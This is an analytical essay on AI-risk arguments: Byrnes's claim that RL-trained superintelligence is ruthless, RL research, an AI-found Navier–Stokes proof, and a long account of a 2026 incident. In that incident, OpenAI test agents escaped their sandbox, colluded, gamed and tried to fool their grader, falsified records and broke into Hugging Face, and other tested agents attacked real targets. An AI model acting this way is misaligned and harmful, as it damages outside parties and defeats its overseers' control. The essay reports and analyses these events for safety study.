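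AlphaZero shows how far search can go without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, received only the rules, played against itself and became better than any person at Go and chess. Ruthlessness does no harm in a board game, and Byrnes is happy for ruthless systems to play chess or design chips. But in "Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, recommended learning from experience as the way forward for AI in general. Byrnes replied that nobody has solved the alignment problem this creates. A chess program can be rewarded for winning because that is exactly what its designer wants, but an agent that runs a company needs some other reward. In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes says nobody knows which reward would keep such an agent from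 trying to kill everyone.

If language models always depend mainly on imitation, Byrnes thinks they will never get far beyond what people already know, and a different method will overtake them. If developers find a way to take language models far beyond human data, he thinks they can do so only by turning them into consequentialist systems. Either way, he argues, the superintelligence is ruthless by default. He expects the first outcome, and thinks the new method will probably work like the human brain, with a learned model of the world and reinforcement learning that never stops.

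Commenters asked how he knew there were only two methods. He answered that conventional programming can also do impressive things but won't produce a superintelligence, and that if another plausible approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is a fair reason to doubt that a separate third method exists. It is less relevant to mixtures of the two methods, which the leading language models now are.

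### The sealed box

People rarely go far beyond their training either. Even leading experts usually take one small step past what others have taught them. Byrnes answers that humanity as a whole has gone a very long way, since nobody gave the people of 30,000 BC a textbook on science or industry. He asks us to imagine millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks language models as we know them could not make the kind of progress that people made over such a period.

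Byrnes argues that the models would struggle to build on what they discovered. They could write their discoveries down and reread them, but he says that models cope badly with a mass of interconnected ideas that were missing from their training. He compares them to people who have never seen linear algebra and try to invent it in one-hour shifts, each leaving notes for the next person. Each newcomer would need more than an hour to absorb the notes, so nobody would add anything.

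The models would therefore have to keep retraining themselves on their discoveries, and they would need a way to choose which ones to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, they would sometimes train on mistakes, become more confident in them and make further mistakes as a result. Byrnes argues that only a test against some objective could prevent this over centuries. Training on the results of that test would gradually outweigh the training on human text, until almost nothing the models had learned by imitation remained.

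Byrnes makes a good case that the models would need a test, but a weaker one about how the test would affect their motives. Mathematicians keep a theorem because its proof is valid, and a system that selects theorems this way doesn't need preferences about the future. But a society in the box would also have to choose which questions to study and how to divide its computers among them, and Byrnes means the test to cover plans and strategies as well as knowledge. Selecting plans by their results is much closer than checking proofs to the training that produced the boat that went in circles.

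One commenter objected that perfect imitators of people would invent writing as people did, so models that failed to invent it in the box would be poor imitators. Byrnes accepts that current models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but he doubts that they can imitate the learning in between well enough to work out a subject nobody has written about. Similarly, a program that copied AlphaZero's moves would play like AlphaZero without learning how AlphaZero improves.

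### What reinforcement learning adds

The dilemma depends on the claim that language models get their competence mainly from pretraining. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes puts the share at 99% and illustrates it with a difficult math proof, using numbers he admits are somewhat invented. A network with random settings might produce the right answer with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on preferences to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to 30%. Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten gained, which is 95% rather than 99%. The exact figure matters less than the idea that later training mostly chooses among habits the model already has.

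His evidence includes *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and after reinforcement learning it solves one of them 80% of the time and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 1% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model has a 92% chance of solving each one, while the trained model still solves only one.

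Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in open models with up to 32 billion parameters, on math, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given only a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of math problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, they read an original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They concluded that the trained models, unlike game-playing agents, had not discovered new strategies.

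Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. An early copy's score on grade-school math rose from about 2% to about 18% with one attempt, and its score with 32 attempts also rose. They saw the narrowing that Yue and colleagues describe only when they first trained the model on worked solutions, and they attribute the narrowing to that step. But Yue and colleagues skipped that step in their math experiments and still found narrowing, so it can't be the whole explanation. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, which may be too few for the original model to catch up.

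Reinforcement learning struggles with problems a model never solves, because if every attempt scores zero, none is better than average and there is nothing to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got round this by having a teacher supply solutions to 20 problems near the edge of the student model's ability in each of three rounds. The share of problems the students could solve within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the teacher helped, this isn't evidence of what reinforcement learning can do alone.

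Reinforcement learning may also teach models to combine old skills into new ones. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions but withheld every example that applied one function to the output of another. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions in this way. Qu tried a similar task with three small models. They could fail to learn the combination even when they performed every step reliably, because they never produced a complete solution for the training to reward. Showing them a modest number of worked combinations beforehand led to large gains. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught models to solve problems with three to five parts, but only if they had already seen two-part examples.

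Other results also depend on how new the task is. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve versions that combined the steps in unfamiliar ways. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. Reinforcement learning seems able to build on an occasional success, which is more than Yue and colleagues thought it could do but much less than AlphaZero achieved. Most of these experiments used small models, and none used as much reinforcement learning as leading companies now do.

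Even if Byrnes is right about competence, pretraining doesn't necessarily determine a model's motives. In his example, post-training makes the right answer 300 times as likely. The same factor would raise a model's use of a cheat from once in 1,000 attempts to 30% of the time. The model would have learned how to cheat from human text and acquired the habit from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 changed in much this way when it increasingly broke promises in order to please its grader. Byrnes himself thinks that training for competence produces more niceness that is only a front, and he doesn't know whether developers can avoid this entirely.

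### Ten thousand agents and one proof

A mathematical result from September 2026 better shows how far beyond human knowledge these systems can go. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds that grow without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that such a flow can break down.

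About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. If all of them worked the whole time, that is about 100 years of agent time. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

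OpenAI published the Lean version of the proof, so others can rerun the check, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. When OpenAI announced the result on 8 September, no outside mathematicians had verified it and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

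There was also a dispute about credit. OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a related problem. It later learned that their result concerned the Euler equations with an added force, and it acknowledges that they solved that problem first. Buckmaster and Alpöge published Lean versions of their work, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. Mathematicians spread rumours about the origin of OpenAI's proof, and Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that the company denied all the allegations.

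If the proof holds up, systems built on language models can do more than repeat what people have written. Byrnes already accepts that they can take a small step beyond existing work. This step was large by the standards of a mathematical career, but people were about to take it themselves. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next of the Clay Institute's problems to be solved. People chose the problem, and the agents could build on decades of published work. In the sealed box, they would have to invent whole fields and then build further fields on those. An 88-hour run can't show whether they would manage that, but it makes a productive society of models seem less far-fetched than it did when Byrnes described the box in February.

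We also can't tell from the proof which side of the dilemma we are on, because the system that found it is unreleased and outsiders can't measure how much of its ability comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning. A commenter asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind if models stayed benign even when reinforcement learning dominated their training. He said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining entirely and still got a system that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model's written reasoning became unrecognisable in any language and it still behaved well. He might also be confused if benign models began to produce results that their pretrained versions had almost no chance of producing, say 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. He added that confusion is weaker than a change of mind, but researchers could at least look for these results.

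### Whether abler models are more consistent

A ruthless superintelligence would also have to pursue its goals consistently, and current models often fail in ways that serve no goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme and several other institutions, tried to measure how much of a model's error is consistent.

They split the error into bias and variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it bias, because it makes the same mistake every time. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance. The researchers defined error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, which gives 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions,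 they used a version based on probabilities.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. The difficulty of the questions did not fully explain this, because among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

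Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

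This is useful evidence against the idea that models automatically become single-minded as they improve. It is weaker evidence about misalignment, because most of the errors were wrong answers on tasks where the researchers believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that bias could come to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. The version of o3 that broke its promise 87% of the time is an example. If we count a broken promise as 1 and a kept one as 0, and treat all the runs as attempts at one task, the squared bias is 0.87², or about 0.76, and the variance is 0.87 × 0.13, or about 0.11. The variance, which is the incoherent part, makes up only 13% of the error.

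Developers can also remove incoherence more easily than bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts and bias did not change. Averaging is often impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone, but the researchers expect other kinds of error correction to have a similar effect. A society of models that made progress for thousands of years would need some form of error correction to keep its mistakes from accumulating. The study therefore supports Byrnes's doubt that current models would succeed in the box, but it provides little evidence about the motives of a system that did.

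### Whether a good character would last

A language model that learned its way to superintelligence would start with a human-like character and might keep it. One commenter on Byrnes's essay imagines an AI with the character of a very good scientist or entrepreneur, who pursues ambitious goals but takes care with anything dangerous. The commenter thinks such a character is more than 50% likely to last if developers keep reinforcing it, but is more nervous about superintelligence. People give some reason for hope, because they interpret new experiences through the values they already have, and this often strengthens those values. This objection is serious because the commenter accepts that the AI would become consequentialist and disputes only that it would become ruthless.

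Byrnes replies that the character would be diluted away. New knowledge would make up a growing share of what the system learned from, and the objective that selected this knowledge would increasingly shape the system. The commenter suggested adding character training throughout, so that its share never fell to nothing. If one example in ten were about character, the share would still be 10% after a thousand years.

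This seems a good answer to dilution itself. It resembles Byrnes's view that people can build civilisations without being ruthless because evolution gave them social instincts. These instincts are part of the brain's reward system, so they keep working for as long as a person learns. Unlike many who share his pessimism, Byrnes also thinks a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as about results. He thinks there is probably a way to build such a system, and he is looking for it.

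Byrnes's deeper objection is that developers can reward only the behaviour they see. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that such a reward can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things", and that a capable agent would end up with the second rule. More character training of this kind would then make the agent better at pretending to be good. Developers might one day read a model's motives from its internal workings, but Byrnes warns that if they trained the model on what they read, it would learn to hide its thoughts. Another commenter answered that overseers can watch everything an AI does and rerun it in altered situations, which people can never do with one another. Byrnes expects a sufficiently clever system to tell an experiment from the real world, and Claude Opus 4 already blackmailed much less often when it concluded that it was in a test.

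## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Overseers can rerun an AI in altered situations only if they can keep it inside the test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had real tools and attacked a real company, so the incident is a better test of the arguments about danger than a video game or staged emails.

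Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports dated 26 August. OpenAI wrote one. The other is by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on what the agents did and why.

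### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions told agents to use only that flaw and said that they would fail if they took another route. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the most they could do. It intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with each other.

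About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw in the program gave no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the programs. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

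### From a note to a break-in

From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found that it could leave notes for other agents in an internal service they all used to install software. Other agents found the notes and replied. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

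Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred from it that a grader would look through their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent the following days trying to fool this grader. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have got a perfect score by handing in the flags they had calculated.

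Hundreds of agents divided the work. Some tried to swap the test programs for easier ones, some tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and some looked for ways to tamper with the grading. One agent coordinated much of this and gave out hundreds of assignments. On 10 July, another agent found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet. The aim was to find private data on the site that would show how the grader worked. The agents got into the company's servers on 11 July, and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said in November that the agents had stolen no critical data.

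Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. Heavy use by agents crashed the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI closed the security gaps it found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents had found new ones by the next day.

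### What the agents' reasoning showed

The models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records that included this reasoning. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 joined to get information about the grader or access to it, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 to get credentials or other access that might be useful more generally, and 21 to help other agents. Most had several reasons. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for answers more than the investigators do. The investigators' account seems more likely, since the agents could already calculate the flags and many were sure that no proper solution existed.

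The records contradict a July report in Fortune (2026) that the models may not even have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

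Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, but a few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another realised it could delete or restart Hugging Face's servers and decided against it on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials. When an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, one of them vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent dropped it.

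At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small trials. They were trying to deceive the automated grader, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that any wanted to deceive people. The clearest cases were on Hugging Face's site, where agents gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions.

### What the investigators could not establish

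Three people could not read 1,300 records in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them but can't rule it out. They also had no time to check the count of motives carefully, so the figure of 97 in 100 is approximate.

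OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to investigate, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last of these matters most for the dispute over AGI. The investigators could not experiment on the research model because OpenAI had locked it away. They also don't know why so many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July, so nobody can say how those agents would have finished their tasks.

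A commenter on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for these restrictions and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. METR itself wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular reinforcement learning runs caused such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

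### Other tests that reached real targets

Another incident that summer involved agents being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). From 25 to 28 July, they took action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging which model was worse would also require the number of runs each had. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the institute's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute also saw signs of possible deception and had not expected anything so severe.

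SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes an Anthropic test in which Mythos 5 did more damage. The setup instructions mentioned a software package that did not exist. The agent published a malicious package on a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One was a security scanner, and the agent used credentials exposed there to get into a security company's systems.

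The design of the tests partly explains this behavior. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately gave its agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. This explanation is weaker for OpenAI's agents, because their instructions named the only method they could use. Still, OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software its customers use.

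A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when a single agent can draw in hundreds of others. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of starting an unauthorised project. If better instructions cut this to 0.01%, the chance that at least one agent starts a project is still 63%. Better instructions might also make the other agents less willing to join, but an experiment on agents working alone would not show this.

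### Which predictions came true

Critics who call the case for danger unfalsifiable can now compare it with a real event. The agents pursued a higher score at the expense of the task, as the boat in OpenAI's racing game did in 2016. Unlike the boat, these agents interpreted their instructions correctly and looked for a way around them.

Across hundreds of different tasks, the agents also sought internet access, credentials and control of computers as means to an end, as instrumental convergence predicts. This is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because the theory is about agents whose final aims differ, and nearly all of these agents had the same final aim of satisfying what they took to be the same grader.

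The attempts to tamper with grading look like a mild form of the reward tampering that Cohen predicted for advanced agents. He doubted that weaker agents would show it, but these agents did, which supports Barnett and colleagues' view that problems will appear early enough to fix. However, OpenAI had about two months of warning signs before the attack and did not prevent it.

Other parts of the classic picture are missing. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off, but some of OpenAI's agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that others could learn from the result. Many were almost out of computing budget or thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose. However, one agreed to end its run with a very large budget left, and reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." When Hugging Face cut off access, some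 of the remaining agents waited for it to return.

The investigators counted seven motives, and none was survival or power for its own sake. The agents were trying to pass a test, and that kind of task ends when the agent submits an answer. But their shared project lasted longer than any one of them, a possibility that the story of a single maximiser leaves out. The agent that left the first note handed its findings to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the shared service.

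In Cohen's argument, a stronger agent would have to bribe the AI guards, but most of OpenAI's agents shared what they found without asking for anything in return. This is a problem for any plan to have copies of a model watch each other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had suggested that ten copies might have to agree before an agent acted. In July, agreement among agents mostly encouraged the attack, although the veto of the email shows that such a check sometimes works.

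### Whether language models are still safer

The agents were language models, but OpenAI had also trained them heavily by reinforcement learning, and in its report it attributes much of their behaviour to that stage. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by comparing its outputs with those of a hidden original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no button to do it. It took control of the machine, changed the time that way, and also received a reward.

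OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had become more common during the runs that contributed to the research model. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed parts of their environment that were off limits. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks this is why they began to improvise their own channels when the tool was missing. Training also sometimes rewarded them for doing so. The research model had been in training while agents were using the earlier message boards.

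This is strong evidence against the idea that a language agent is safe because it understands plain instructions. It does not count against Cohen and Hutter's claim about systems that only imitate people, since no such system took part. If anything, it supports their contrast between imitation and reinforcement learning, because the cheating increased during reinforcement learning. But OpenAI did not run the same test on a version of the model without that training, so we don't know how much each stage contributed. Pretraining gave the agents their knowledge of Hugging Face and may also have given them their loyalty to one another, since "Peers doing it" is an excuse people often use.

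Language agents did have one advantage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had expected. The agents wrote down their motives in words, so the investigators could reconstruct them. But nobody at OpenAI acted on what the agents had written until after the attack.

### How people interpreted it

In September, Amodei cited the agents' behaviour when he called for slower development. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one people get.

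OpenAI accepts that its models' actions were misaligned, but attributes them to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The scale was unusual, but this explanation understates how often these conditions had already occurred together. OpenAI's own timeline shows agents with blocked tasks leaving each other messages in May, and two other organisations' agents attacked real targets within a few months.

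Like the critics at *Breakthrough Journal*, Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, played down the agents' intentions, telling Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. But the argument for danger does not require malice. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* described Hugging Face as a shortcut and listed four conditions that make such an attack more likely: the task is very hard or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agents have broad abilities, and the scoring doesn't penalize harm to outsiders. Many ordinary business tasks could meet all four.

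Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, according to Pinsent Masons. That seems unlikely for the OpenAI incident, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. It seems even less likely for the British tests, because AISI does not sell models.

The most serious sceptical reading is that the break-in was a failure of computer security, with known remedies. This fits Jensen Huang's view that companies can engineer safety into their products. SC Media recommends such remedies, including stronger network isolation and credentials that give access to fewer systems. These measures would probably have stopped or limited the July attack. But OpenAI had already tried to isolate its agents, and they got out through previously unknown software flaws. These defences have to improve as fast as the agents do, and it helps if the agents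 keep writing down their plans. Wijk and colleagues noticed that these agents tried to falsify their actions but did not seem to be trying to hide their reasoning. They suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning, so the agents had not learned to hide it.
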